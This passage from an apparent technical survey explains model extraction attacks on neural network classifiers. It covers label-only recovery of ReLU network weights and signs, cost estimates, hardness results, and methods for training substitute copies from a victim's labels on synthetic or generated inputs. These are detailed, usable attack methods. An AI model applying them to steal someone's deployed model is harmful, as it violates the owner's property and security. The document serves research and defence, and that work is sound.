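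The first round of grouping therefore mostly finds neurons in the first layer, whose switching planes are the same everywhere. Once the attacker knows the first layer's weights, biases and signs, they can calculate h₁ and h₂ at every remaining dual point. In terms of h₁ and h₂, the second-layer neuron switches at h₁ + 3h₂ = 5 in every region. The attacker converts the dual spaces to these coordinates and repeats the grouping. After recovering the second layer, they do the same for the third. At each stage they discard the dual points where a neuron they have already recovered switches.

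Deeper layers require more dual points because some neurons in the previous layer are off. Where h₂ is off, the equation reduces to h₁ = 5, and a dual point there gives no information about the weight 3. In a typical region about half of the previous layer is off, so two dual points per neuron are no longer enough. The rank test also changes from checking for full rank to comparing the rank with the number of previous-layer neurons that are on at one or both of the dual points.

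Neurons that rarely switch on are the worst cases, because the attacker needs at least one dual point where each is on. In Carlini and colleagues' main experiment, a few thousand dual points were enough for the early layers, but later layers could need millions.

Biswas and colleagues compared ReLU with Leaky ReLU, which passes on a small fraction of a negative sum instead of zero. On their largest artificial network, they recovered the weight directions of 51 to 57 neurons in the deepest hidden layer with Leaky ReLU and none with ReLU. Leaky ReLU didn't help in every layer or network. Their code used gradients and the victim's true weights.

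Carlini and colleagues attacked a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and four hidden layers, three with 256 neurons and one with 64. They recovered the signatures in about 16 hours on a 256-core machine with graphics processors, and the weights were usually correct to at least 18 bits, or about five decimal digits.

This experiment tested the method's parts, but an outsider could not have run it as an attack, because the researchers computed the boundary normals from the victim's gradients and used the true weights of the earlier layers when attacking each later one. They also left out the time needed to group the dual points. They estimated that comparing every pair among about a million dual points would have taken weeks. They confirmed separately that the grouping worked.

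### Grouping with four normals

Zirui Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks*, look for a way to group the dual points with less computation. The original test builds a matrix of more than 6,000 directions to compare two dual points of a network with 3,072 inputs. Each comparison took about 2.3 seconds on their machine, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of dual points.

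Their first method, the normal rank check, uses the boundary normals instead of the dual spaces. A neuron's weights are a combination of the two normals at any of its dual points. If two dual points belong to the same neuron, the same weights can be made from either pair of normals. In the example:

(1, 1, 1) − (0, 0, 1) = (1, 2, 1) − (0, 1, 1) = (1, 1, 0).

The four normals are then linearly dependent, so their matrix has rank below 4. For different neurons, the rank is normally 4. This test is equivalent to the original one, but its matrix has four rows instead of thousands. The test needs at least four coordinates, because four vectors in three dimensions are always dependent.

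The second method estimates each neuron's signature from a single dual point. With normals n₁ and n₂ scaled to length 1, it calculates

v = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂)n₂,

which is the part of n₁ that is perpendicular to n₂. If n₂ comes from the side where the neuron is off, the neuron's weights are what distinguishes n₁ from n₂, and v keeps the part of them perpendicular to n₂. In a space with many dimensions, random directions are nearly perpendicular to each other, so v loses little and points almost along the weights. The attacker can't tell which side is which, so they calculate v both ways and use whichever version gives the better match.

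Zirui Chen and colleagues prove that, for neurons with d random weights, the average of 1 − |cos φ| is at most 1/d, where φ is the angle between v and the weights. They measured a value of about 0.008 in the network with 3,072 inputs, which corresponds to an angle of 7 degrees. In a network with 64 neurons per layer, the value was around 0.06, or about 20 degrees, and wrong matches were more common. Comparing two dual points takes only a few inner products.

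They timed all three methods on the first layer of the larger network:

| Dual points | Original rank test | Normal rank check | Approximate signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.8 hours | 3.6 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 2,000 | 847 hours (estimated) | 4.4 minutes | 68 seconds |

The estimate is the measured time per pair multiplied by the number of pairs. Neither new method made a false match in these tests, and with 2,000 dual points the approximate signatures missed about one true match in a thousand.

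The approximate signatures are less reliable in deeper layers. When fewer than ten of the previous layer's neurons were on at both dual points, only 20% to 26% of the reported matches were correct. Zirui Chen and colleagues therefore skipped such pairs, which left about 9% of the dual points in the third layer and 21% in the fourth ungrouped.

### Results on fully connected networks

Zirui Chen and colleagues tested label-only signature recovery on a classifier of handwritten digits with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used labels to find the dual points and measure the normals, then grouped the points with one of their two methods, depending on the layer.

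| Hidden layer | Signatures recovered | Queries | Time | Largest parameter error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 of 64 | 21 million | 3 minutes | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 2 | 64 of 64 | 1.8 billion | 4.2 hours | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 3 | 26 of 64 | 4.9 billion | 6.6 hours | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ |

They stopped at 26 neurons in the third layer to keep the experiment practical. They estimated that the original grouping method would have needed about 1,480 hours for the second layer.

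The experiments on the second and third layers started from the true weights of all earlier layers, because the existing sign-recovery method got some of the deeper signs wrong. For these two layers, the table therefore shows only that labels can reveal one layer's signatures to someone who already has the earlier layers' weights.

The researchers queried a model on their own computer. At Google's 2019 limit of 1,800 requests per minute, the queries for the second layer alone would take nearly two years.

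They also ran the attack on the network with 3,072 inputs, but there they used the victim's gradients to find the dual points, so the attack needed more than labels. With 100,000 dual points, they recovered all 256 signatures in the first layer in 6.4 hours and 238 of 256 in the second in 4.2 hours. Perfect grouping would also have recovered 238, so the new method did not cause the 18 misses. They estimated that grouping for the first layer would take 94 years with the original method.

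This run used 7.2 million queries, or about 72 for each of its 100,000 dual points. Finding and measuring the same points from labels would take 246,000 queries each, or about 25 billion in total, and faster grouping would not reduce that total.

### Convolutional networks

Image classifiers often begin with convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image. Each position of the kernel acts as a neuron, and all these neurons share the kernel's weights. Many networks then apply max pooling, which divides the neurons' outputs into small windows and keeps only the largest value in each.

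With max pooling, the boundary can bend not only where a neuron switches on or off, but also where one neuron overtakes another as the largest in its window. At this second kind of bend, the normal changes by a multiple of the difference between the two neurons' weights, which is the kernel in one position minus the kernel in another.

The bends all depend on the same kernel, so an attacker who knows which neuron or pair of neurons caused each one can combine all the dual points in one set of equations for the kernel. Grouping the dual points by neuron would leave most of them unused. Zirui Chen and colleagues give the example of a layer with 36 neurons in nine windows of four, which has 36 possible bends of the first kind and 54 of the second. An attacker might collect 90 dual points from this layer without finding two from the same bend.

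The attacker identifies the neurons from their approximate signatures. A neuron connects only to the patch of the image under its kernel, so its weights are zero everywhere else. The approximate signature has zeros in the same places, and the attacker compares these zeros with the pattern expected for each neuron and each competing pair.

Zirui Chen and colleagues used this method on a version of LeNet-5, a small image classifier from 1998, updated with ReLU and max pooling. They recovered both convolutional layers from labels alone in 12.7 hours, with a largest error of about 10⁻¹¹. Here they did use their own recovered first layer to attack the second, since finding the signs is much easier in convolutional layers. The two layers contain about 2,600 weights and biases, and the attack took 2.1 billion queries, or roughly 800,000 per parameter. An earlier attack by the same researchers, which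 needed the victim's raw scores, recovered the same layers with 164 million queries, about a thirteenth as many.

Sun and colleagues are credited with the first label-only attack on convolutional networks, carried out earlier in 2026 on a LeNet-5 with average pooling. Average pooling is a weighted sum, so it adds no bends. The attack took 191 hours and 5.4 billion queries for the second convolutional layer alone, and Li and colleagues have since improved on it. Zirui Chen and colleagues' LeNet-5 result covers only the convolutional layers, not the fully connected layers after them, which hold most of a standard LeNet-5's parameters.

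## Can a whole neural network be recovered from labels alone?

Yes, but so far this has worked only on small networks and has taken great effort. In September 2026, Ito and colleagues recovered trained networks with four and six hidden layers of 16 neurons each from labels alone, and they believe they were the first to do so. Earlier label-only attacks lacked a practical way to find the neurons' signs, and an attacker needs the signs of one layer before starting on the next.

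### Why the attack stops without the sign

In the three-neuron example, the dual points of h₁ gave its signature as either (1, 1, 0) or (−1, −1, 0). Both versions switch at the plane x₁ + x₂ = 0, but they are active on opposite sides of it. At the input (3, 0, 0), the true neuron outputs 3 and the flipped one outputs 0. At (−3, 0, 0), the outputs are swapped.

The next layer's weights can compensate for a wrong positive multiplier on a neuron's weights and bias, but not for a wrong sign. Since max(0, z) = z + max(0, −z), the next layer would need z in addition to the flipped neuron's output, and the layer does not in general provide it.

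Getting the sign of a first-layer neuron wrong then leads the attacker to wrong weights in the next layer. Suppose a second-layer neuron computes max(0, h₁ + 3h₂ − 5), where h₁ and h₂ are first-layer outputs. It switches where h₁ + 3h₂ = 5, for example at (h₁, h₂) = (5, 0) and (2, 1). If the attacker has the sign of h₁ wrong, they calculate these points as (0, 0) and (0, 1), and wrongly conclude that the neuron switches where h₁ is zero.

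Guessing the neurons' signs works only for narrow layers. A layer of 16 neurons has 65,536 possible sign combinations, while a layer of 256 has about 10⁷⁷. Carlini and colleagues point out that the earlier label-only attack, which had to guess, would have needed 2²⁵⁶ steps on their CIFAR-10 network.

### Walking away from the bend in both directions

Carlini and colleagues find a neuron's sign by walking along the decision boundary from a dual point, first to one side of the neuron's switching plane and then to the other. The neuron's output stays at zero on the side where it is off. On the side where it is on, its output grows with every step and pushes neurons in later layers towards switching, so the walk there tends to reach a bend caused by a later layer sooner.

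The attacker encounters bends from earlier layers, which they can identify because they already know those layers. At each of these bends, they have to find the boundary's new normal before continuing. When they reach a bend that no earlier neuron explains, they attribute it to a later layer and record the distance.

The shorter distance is only a hint, because the walk also changes the outputs of other neurons in the same layer, which in turn affect later layers. Carlini and colleagues therefore counted each dual point as one vote. They estimated that a reliable result requires about 100 dual points per neuron in the first layer and about 1,000 per neuron in deeper layers.

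Doing this from labels would take many queries. With 1,000 dual points, the attacker makes 2,000 walks for each neuron. If each walk met just one bend from an earlier layer, and measuring the new normal from scratch took 123,000 queries, as estimated earlier, the walks would take 246 million queries per neuron. Small errors in a normal can also produce false bends, and a step that is too long can miss a real one.

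### Comparing the two normals

Ito and colleagues found a way to get the signs from the boundary normals on both sides of each dual point, which the attacker has already measured. Only the normal on the "on" side contains a multiple of the neuron's own weights, so it tends to line up more closely with the signature, in one direction or the other.

For h₁, the cosines between the signature (1, 1, 0) and the normals measured earlier, when squared, are:

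| Dual point | Side where x₁ + x₂ < 0 | Side where x₁ + x₂ > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0.67 |
| (−3, 3, −1) | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The right-hand column is larger both times, so h₁ is on where x₁ + x₂ is positive, and its weights are (1, 1, 0). Squaring removes the cosine's sign, which depends on whether the neuron raises or lowers the final score at that point.

In larger networks a single comparison is unreliable, so the method averages the difference between the two squares over many dual points. It also needs two corrections. The earlier layers stretch some directions and shrink others, so the method first converts the normals to the coordinates of the neuron's input. Training also tends to give neurons in the same layer similar weights, so an "off" normal made from these weights can line up with the signature by chance. The method therefore downweights directions that many of the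 other signatures share.

Ito and colleagues estimate that, when both corrections are applied and half of a layer's neurons are on, the variance of the cosine is about three times as large on the "on" side as on the "off" side. About 45 dual points should then be enough for a confident answer.

They tested the two methods on the same 50 dual points per neuron, in a digit classifier with five hidden layers of 128 neurons:

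| Hidden layer | Neurons tested | Correct signs, cosine method | Correct signs, boundary walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 128 | 127 | 105 |
| 3 | 128 | 128 | 85 |
| 4 | 128 | 128 | 80 |
| 5 | 126 | 123 | 67 |
| Total | 510 | 506 | 337 |

In the fifth layer, the walk was right for 53% of the neurons, barely better than chance. But the test used only 50 dual points, far fewer than the 1,000 that Carlini and colleagues recommend for these layers, so it measures how well each method does with a small sample rather than how accurate the walk can become. Both methods also started from exact signatures and exact earlier layers, and the walk used access to the network's internals to detect bends.

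The table omits the first layer because a simpler test works there when the network has more inputs than first-layer neurons. At a dual point of h₁, the normal on the side where h₁ is off must be a combination of the other neurons' weights, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The normals at the first dual point are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Only (0, 0, 1) is such a combination, so h₁ is off on that side.

In deeper layers, the other neurons' weights can usually combine to form any direction, so the test doesn't distinguish the two sides at first. Once the attacker knows most of the signs, they can leave out the neurons that are off at a given dual point, and the test works. Ito and colleagues used it to correct the four signs that the cosine method got wrong.

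### From a partial test to a complete extraction

In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Carlini and colleagues say they validated their approach by "extracting nearly one million parameters" from a CIFAR-10 classifier, which has 935,370 parameters and 832 hidden neurons. The experiment used gradients and the true weights of earlier layers. Ito and colleagues report that the sign recovery also used inside access to calculate the normals exactly and to read from the neurons' internal states which one had switched. The experiment supports the geometry behind the attack, but it doesn't show that someone with only labels could recover the network.

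Carlini and colleagues later added a complete label-only extraction to the online version of their paper. The target network had 32 inputs, three hidden layers of 32 neurons and ten outputs. They constructed it for this extraction instead of training it. The weight vectors within each hidden layer were perpendicular to each other, and the biases made each neuron active on about half of the sampled inputs.

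Ito and colleagues explain why this design makes the signs much easier to find. The attacker looks for dual points where every neuron in the earlier layers is on, which are hard to find in ordinary networks. If the attacker walks from such a point on the "off" side, the later layers don't change until an earlier neuron switches. So if a bend from a later layer appears before any earlier neuron switches, the attacker knows this is the "on" side without taking a vote.

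Ito and colleagues ran their own attack on four networks trained in the usual way, two on handwritten digits and two on pictures of clothing. Each network had 784 inputs, ten outputs and 16 neurons per hidden layer.

| Training data | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons recovered | Queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 98.5% |
| Digits | 6 | 93 of 96 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 99.9% |
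| Clothing | 4 | 64 of 64 | 5.3 billion (2^32.3) | 100.0% |
| Clothing | 6 | 95 of 96 | 106 billion (2^36.6) | 99.7% |

The four neurons missing from the table were active for at most 1% of random inputs, if ever. The recovered signatures were accurate to about five decimal places. Ito and colleagues measured agreement on 100,000 inputs drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, not on images of digits or clothing.

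They suggest that numerical errors and missing neurons could explain the remaining disagreements. The network with the lowest agreement had no missing neurons, so numerical error is the more likely cause there.

On a network with four hidden layers and 13,546 parameters, the attack used about 390,000 queries per parameter. A ten-class label can carry at most 3.3 bits, so six labels could in principle specify a parameter to 20 bits of precision. Finding dual points and measuring their normals took nearly all the queries, about 266,000 per dual point. Calculating the signatures and signs afterwards took between two minutes and a little over an hour.

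The networks with six hidden layers have only 4% more parameters, but their extraction took 20 times as many queries, because Ito and colleagues collected 400,000 dual points instead of 20,000. They didn't test whether fewer points would have been enough.

At the Google rate limit and Amazon price quoted earlier, the two sizes of network would cost:

| Hidden layers | Queries per parameter | Time at 1,800 queries a minute | Price at $0.0001 a query |
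|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 390,000 | 5.6 years | $530,000 |
| 6 | 7.5 million | 112 years | $10.6 million |

If the number of queries needed to find a dual point grows in proportion to the number of inputs, finding one on the CIFAR-10 network would take about a million queries. Finding a million of them would take about a trillion.

The narrow layers also make these networks a weak test of sign recovery. An attacker could try all 65,536 sign combinations for a layer of 16 neurons, but trying every combination for a layer of 128 is impossible. The evidence that the cosine method works on wider layers comes from the earlier test, in which the attacker already had exact signatures.

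### False neurons and weights that never show

Ito and colleagues had to solve two further problems to get from the signatures of one layer to a complete network. The first is that dual points of a neuron in the next layer can look like dual points of the layer under attack. For example, the second-layer neuron max(0, h₁ + 3h₂ − 5) switches between off and on at the plane x₁ + 4x₂ = 11 wherever h₁ and h₂ are both on. Two of its dual points from that region can therefore pass the grouping test for the first layer, leading the attacker to infer a first-layer neuron with weights (1, 4, 0) that doesn't exist.

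A real first-layer neuron has the same switching plane everywhere, so the attacker can check whether the decision boundary also bends where it crosses that plane in another region. The false neuron normally fails this check. For example, where h₂ is off, the second-layer neuron switches at h₁ = 5, and crossing x₁ + 4x₂ = 11 has no effect on that neuron.

The boundary's own normal can also be mistaken for a signature, and the earlier check for a shared normal doesn't always catch this. In a deeper layer, two dual points may share a flat piece in that layer's coordinates but have different normals in the input space, because different earlier neurons are on. Ito and colleagues translate each candidate signature back into input coordinates at every dual point in its group and reject it if it lines up with a measured normal at more than 99% of them.

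The second problem is that some weights don't affect where a neuron switches. Suppose two neurons output a = max(0, x₁ − 1) and c = max(0, x₁), and a neuron in the next layer outputs max(0, 2c + 3a − 1). This neuron switches only at x₁ = 0.5, where a is 0. The weight 3 affects its output whenever x₁ is above 1, but can't be recovered from the neuron's dual points. Ito and colleagues call such a weight unreachable.

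In other cases, suitable dual points exist but are rare. The attacker can start from a known dual point and follow the intersection of the neuron's switching plane and the decision boundary toward a region where the missing input is on. Ito and colleagues tried up to 16 starting points for each missing weight. For an unreachable weight, they looked for its effect in the next layer, using a technique they had developed for neurons that never switch off.

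### Neurons that never switch off

The claim that label-only extraction takes polynomial time assumes that an attacker can find dual points for every neuron without too many queries. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, presented by the same three researchers at CRYPTO 2026, showed that this assumption becomes less realistic as networks get deeper.

The example network contains a difficult neuron, h₃ = max(0, x₃ + 10). It switches off only when x₃ falls to −10, which has a chance of less than one in 10²³ for a standard Gaussian input, so h₃ is a persistent neuron for such inputs. An attacker who never sees it switch might leave it out, but the copy would then be badly wrong because h₃ adds x₃ + 10 to the score. A dead neuron, which never switches on, can be left out without error because its output is always zero.

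The researchers trained 20-layer networks with 256 neurons per hidden layer on images of digits and clothing. The lowest probability of any neuron in a layer being on, or being off, shrank exponentially with depth. They then collected a million dual points and found that a neuron's share of them was roughly proportional to its switching probability, 2p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the neuron is on. By that rule, a neuron that is on for 99.99% of inputs produces about 1/2,500 as many dual points as one that is on for half of them. The number of queries needed to recover every neuron can therefore grow exponentially with depth.

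Leaving out even one persistent neuron makes recovery of the next layer less accurate. In another test, the researchers treated a persistent neuron in the ninth layer as zero and tried to recover the signatures of the tenth. Adding dual points reduced the error at first, but it then levelled off. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks, but an attacker can't choose the width of the network under attack.

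Their solution, cross-layer extraction, uses the next layer's dual points. Suppose a second-layer neuron switches where

h₁ + 3h₂ + 2h₃ = 25.

While h₃ is on, it equals x₃ + 10, and the condition becomes

h₁ + 3h₂ + 2x₃ = 5.

The attacker can already calculate h₁ and h₂. They look for a relation among h₁, h₂ and the three inputs, and find the coefficients 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2. The last three are twice the weights of h₃, (0, 0, 1), so the attacker has found its signature without seeing h₃ switch. In the copy, they replace h₃ with a weighted sum without the max(0, ·) step.

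The known outputs h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs, so some relations among the five quantities hold no matter which neuron caused the bend. Two dual points are therefore not enough to show that they come from the same neuron. In tests on digit classifiers, three dual points were enough for layers of 128 or 256 neurons, and four for layers of 64.

If a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker can't separate their weights, because the next layer receives only weighted sums of them. Any set of weight vectors that produces the same sums works equally well. In three test networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the method found the correct number and recovered the space of possible sums to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸.

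The copy is wrong only if a neuron behaves differently from how the attacker classified it. If n neurons are each off with probability at most ε, and m neurons are each on with probability at most ε, the copy agrees with the victim with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. For 13 persistent neurons and a probability of one in a million, at most 13 inputs in a million get a different label. The attack doesn't fully recover the weights, and the guarantee depends on the distribution of inputs.

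The CRYPTO paper calls both its own attack and Carlini and colleagues' original "entirely theoretical", because both attacks assume that the attacker can measure dual points without noise. The September experiments handled the noise of real label queries on networks with up to six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. They found no persistent neurons in those networks, so nobody has yet used cross-layer extraction on a persistent neuron in a complete attack.

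### Networks that no efficient attacker can learn

Results from learning theory rule out an efficient method that works for every possible network. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2022) includes a proof based on pseudorandom functions, which have a secret key. Without the key, no efficient program can tell their outputs from coin tosses, even if it chooses the inputs. If a ReLU network of modest size can compute such a function, an efficient learner can't predict the network's outputs, because predicting them would distinguish them from coin tosses.

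This result already holds for networks of depth six under the decisional Diffie–Hellman assumption, which is standard in cryptography. The learner in the proof sees the network's numerical output. An attacker who sees only labels has no more information, because the label can be computed from the output.

These hardness results are consistent with the claim by Carlini and colleagues, who say that their attack can fail on a network designed to resist it and assume that the attacker can find enough dual points and solve the resulting equations. If a network computes a pseudorandom function, at least one of these assumptions must fail. But the proof gives no reason to think that ordinary image classifiers are this hard to extract. The evidence that trained networks become harder to extract with depth comes from the experiments on persistent neurons.

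In theory, an attacker who sees numerical outputs has better prospects against shallow networks. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for learning any ReLU network with one hidden layer, with accuracy measured on Gaussian inputs. Known lower bounds for learning from random examples suggest that the ability to choose inputs matters here.

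### Rebuilding a network from partial information

An attacker who recovers only some of the weights can fill in the rest by training. Biswas and colleagues (October 2026) start with recovered weight directions, search for signs that reproduce the victim's labels, estimate the biases from dual points, and fit the output layer. They then keep the recovered weights fixed and train the rest of the network on the victim's labels.

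On two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the copies agreed with the victims on 56.40% and 58.29% of inputs. Random guessing among ten equally common classes would give 10%. The copies did better on three measures than copies that Biswas and colleagues trained by distillation, which uses the victim's answers but no recovered weights. However, the recovery stages used the victim's gradients, hidden activations and true weights, so the method did not reach this agreement from labels alone.

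Biswas and colleagues got much higher agreement on small networks that they generated artificially. Across 40 runs on the two smallest, the copies agreed with the victims on between 98.90% and 99.92% of 5,000 inputs held out of training. When they stopped the boundary walk from using the victim's weights, it found the signs less accurately, but the final agreement remained high. The later training evidently made up for many of the errors, so high agreement wasn't evidence that the signs were right.

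### What the attacker has to assume

The complete attack assumes that the attacker knows how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each. Otherwise, it is harder to tell when a layer has been fully recovered or whether an unexplained bend comes from the next layer. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses this requirement. Ito and colleagues also assume that the victim has fully connected layers with ReLU neurons, although the previous section described versions for some convolutional layers.

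The attacker must be able to send any real numbers as inputs. About half of the values in a standard Gaussian input are negative, and an ordinary image file can't store negative pixels. Rounding would also prevent the fine bisections the attack needs.

The attack also requires the victim to compute precisely. Common 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so bisecting much further mostly measures the victim's rounding errors. Errors in one recovered layer carry over to the next, which makes precision more important as the network gets deeper.

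Finally, the same input must always get the same label. At 266,000 queries per dual point, an error rate of one label in 10,000 would produce about 27 wrong labels per dual point, and a single wrong label can misdirect a bisection. Repeating each query and taking the majority label would multiply a query count already in the billions.

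## How is a copy trained from labels on synthetic inputs?

Someone who wants a working copy, and doesn't need the victim's weights, can train one like any other classifier, using made-up inputs and the victim's labels for them. Tramèr and colleagues' adaptive retraining did this on small models. For image classifiers, the attacker repeats four steps:

1. Make a batch of inputs.
2. Query the victim with each one.
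3. Train the copy on the labels collected so far.
4. Use the copy to make the next batch, and go back to step 2.

The methods differ mostly in step 4. The attacker owns the copy, so they can read its probabilities and its gradient (how its outputs change with each input value) without querying the original classifier. The labels received so far determine the next query, as in other forms of active learning.

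A copy can fit every training label and still be wrong elsewhere. The earlier victim returns label 1 if 2x₁ + x₂ > 4, so it gives (1, 1) label 0 and (1, 3) label 1. A copy that returns label 1 if x₂ > 2 labels both correctly, along with every other input that has x₁ = 1. But if inputs are spread evenly over the square where x₁ and x₂ each range from 0 to 4, the copy's label differs from the victim's on 37.5% of them.

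### Extending a few seed examples

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, introduced a version of this loop called Jacobian-based dataset augmentation. The attacker starts with a small set of examples, S₀, and extends it in rounds. As *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018) and *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) describe it, each round adds one new input for every existing one:

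new input = x + λ · sgn(J_F(x)[O(x)]).

Here O(x) is the victim's label for x, and J_F(x)[O(x)] contains the slope of the copy's output for that label with respect to each input value. The function sgn replaces each slope with +1, −1 or 0, so λ sets how far each value moves.

In the example, the copy's output for label 1 rises with x₂ and doesn't depend on x₁, so the signs at (1, 3) are (0, 1). A λ of 0.5 gives the new input (1, 3.5), and a λ of −0.5 gives (1, 2.5), which is closer to the copy's boundary. Neither step changes x₁, so the new labels match the copy's predictions and don't correct its mistake. A real network starts with random weights and few of its slopes are exactly zero, but the new inputs still depend on what the copy has learned so far.

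Each round doubles the training set, so n seeds require n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. With 100 seeds, that is 6,400 queries after six rounds and 102,400 after ten. *Transferability in Machine Learning* limits this growth with reservoir sampling, which keeps a random selection of κ new inputs per round after the first σ rounds. The total number of queries is then n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With 100 seeds, three doubling rounds and 400 new inputs in each of the next seven, ten rounds take 3,600 queries.

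Attackers trained these copies mainly to build adversarial examples. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports that such examples fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.19% of the time and one hosted by Google 88.94% of the time. These rates don't measure the copy's accuracy or its agreement with the victim.

*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (2018) describes a later test that measured the copy's accuracy. A version of the method queried a classifier of handwritten digits 64,000 times, and the resulting copy labelled about 96% of test digits correctly. Digits are easy to classify, however, and the method needs seed examples that resemble the original classifier's training data.

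### Seeking inputs with uncertain labels

Other methods change an input until the copy gives several classes similar probabilities, then query the victim with the changed input. BEST (Li et al., 2023) starts with real images, which needn't come from the victim's training set. For a victim with K classes, it alters each image to bring the copy's probability for each class close to 1/K, without changing any pixel by more than a set limit.

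Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Free Hard-Label Robustness Stealing Attack*, remove the limit and maximise the entropy of the copy's probabilities,

H = −Σ p_i log p_i.

The entropy of the copy's prediction is 0 when the copy assigns all the probability to one class, 0.69 when two classes tie, and 2.30 when ten classes tie.

They compared the two methods on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 victim, starting from half of the test photographs in CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the copy still labels correctly after an attack alters them.

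| Inputs used to query the victim | Copy's accuracy | Copy's robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-probability inputs (BEST's method) | 43.98% | 15.78% |
| Adversarial examples | 34.76% | 20.32% |
| High-entropy inputs | 49.38% | 19.60% |

In a separate test with a different copy architecture, restoring the pixel limit lowered the entropy method's accuracy by 1.3 points and its robust accuracy by 3.1 points. Restoring BEST's objective lowered them by 1.9 and 0.7 points.

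As printed in the paper, however, the two objectives are equivalent. The formula for BEST minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the copy's probabilities from the uniform distribution. This divergence equals log K − H, where K is the number of classes and H is the entropy, so reducing it raises the entropy by the same amount. The methods still behaved differently in a two-feature demonstration with no limit on the changes, so the code probably calculates the divergence in the opposite direction. That version heavily penalises near-zero probability for any class, which moves inputs towards points where all the classes meet. Entropy is also highest there, but the search stops after ten steps, often near a border between only a few classes.

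CloudLeak, another boundary-seeking method, uses a model already trained on other data to build adversarial examples near the victim's boundary. Biton Dor and Mirsky (2024), in *Efficient Model Extraction via Boundary Sampling*, wrote their own version because they found no working public code. On CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10% accuracy, their copies reached 36.2% starting from an auxiliary image collection and 19% starting from random pixels. On pictures of clothing, random pixels did better, reaching 74.9% compared with 67.1% for the image collection. They describe CloudLeak as an attack that uses scores, so these figures don't measure how well it works with labels alone.

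### Training a generator without the victim's gradient

An attacker with no seed images can train a generator, a neural network that turns random numbers into images. Training it requires calculating how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. If the loss depends on the victim's output, an outsider can't do this calculation because it has to pass through the victim.

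Attackers who see scores can estimate the victim's gradient by changing an image slightly and comparing the scores. *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting* (Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu, 2022) reports that two such methods, MAZE and DFME, need about 20 million queries. With hard labels, most of these estimates would be zero, so Sanyal and colleagues use the copy's gradient instead.

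Early in training, the copy's gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose an attacker wants an input with label 1 and starts from (0, 0), using the copy whose boundary is at x₂ = 2. The copy's gradient leads to (0, 3), which the copy labels 1 and the victim labels 0. Raising x₁ would have been twice as effective on the victim, but the copy's gradient has no x₁ component. The query is still useful because the victim's label corrects the copy in the next round of training.

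Sanyal and colleagues first train a copy on an initial set of images, then use it to guide the generator. In one experiment, that first copy labelled only 44.57% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

The generator can also learn to make images that the copy, but not the victim, assigns to the wanted class. Yuan and colleagues limit this by training the generator for only ten steps per batch, softening the target labels, and randomly cropping and flipping the images during training. Without the cropping and flipping, their final copy's accuracy fell from 77.86% to 74.99%. Softening the labels made a smaller difference of 0.8 points. The effect of the number of steps is unclear, since accuracy was 76.98% with three steps, 75.39% with fifteen and 76.81% with twenty. In another approach, published in 2023, Beetham and colleagues train two copies at once and use one in place of the victim.

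### Turning distances into soft labels

*Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* (Wang, 2021) introduces ZSDB3KD, a method that recovers some of the information missing from hard labels. It measures each input's distance to the victim's boundaries with other classes, uses these distances to build a soft label (a set of class probabilities), and trains the copy on it. If a picture labelled "cat" needs only a small change to become "dog" but a large one to become "truck", the soft label gives "dog" a higher probability than "truck".

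Wang first tested this on the victim's training images, then extended it to synthetic images placed as far as possible from the victim's decision boundaries, where images are clearer examples of their class.

Measuring these distances takes many queries. With ten classes, each input needs nine distances, one for each other class. If each measurement took 1,000 queries, like the rough HopSkipJump search described earlier, one soft label would take 9,000. Sanyal and colleagues put ZSDB3KD's total at 4 billion queries. They report that its copies reached 59.46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the victim's accuracy was 79.30%, and 50.18% when the victim was a stronger model with 93.65% accuracy.

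### Adding an image prior and balancing the classes

DFMS-HL, Sanyal and colleagues' method, uses one hard label per generated image and about 8 million queries in total. The attacker starts with a set of images that may be unrelated to the victim's task. The attacker then jointly trains a generator to imitate these images and a second network, the discriminator, to tell generated images from the originals. The originals act as a prior that keeps the generator's output close to a chosen kind of picture.

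The attacker then trains a first copy on 50,000 labelled images and uses it to adjust the generator. After training a fresh copy on another 50,000 queries, they alternate between one training step for the generator and one for the copy. The copy trains on the victim's labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. The generator's loss has two parts,

L_G = L_adv + λ Σ α_j log α_j,

where L_adv is lower when the generated images pass for originals, and α_j is the copy's average probability for class j over a batch.

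The second part, the class-diversity loss, is lowest when all classes have the same average probability. With two classes, averages of 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.33, while equal averages give −0.69. Without this loss, the generator may produce very few images of some classes, and the copy then hardly learns them. But the loss measures only averages, so a batch of clear cats and clear dogs in equal numbers scores the same as a batch in which every image is half cat and half dog.

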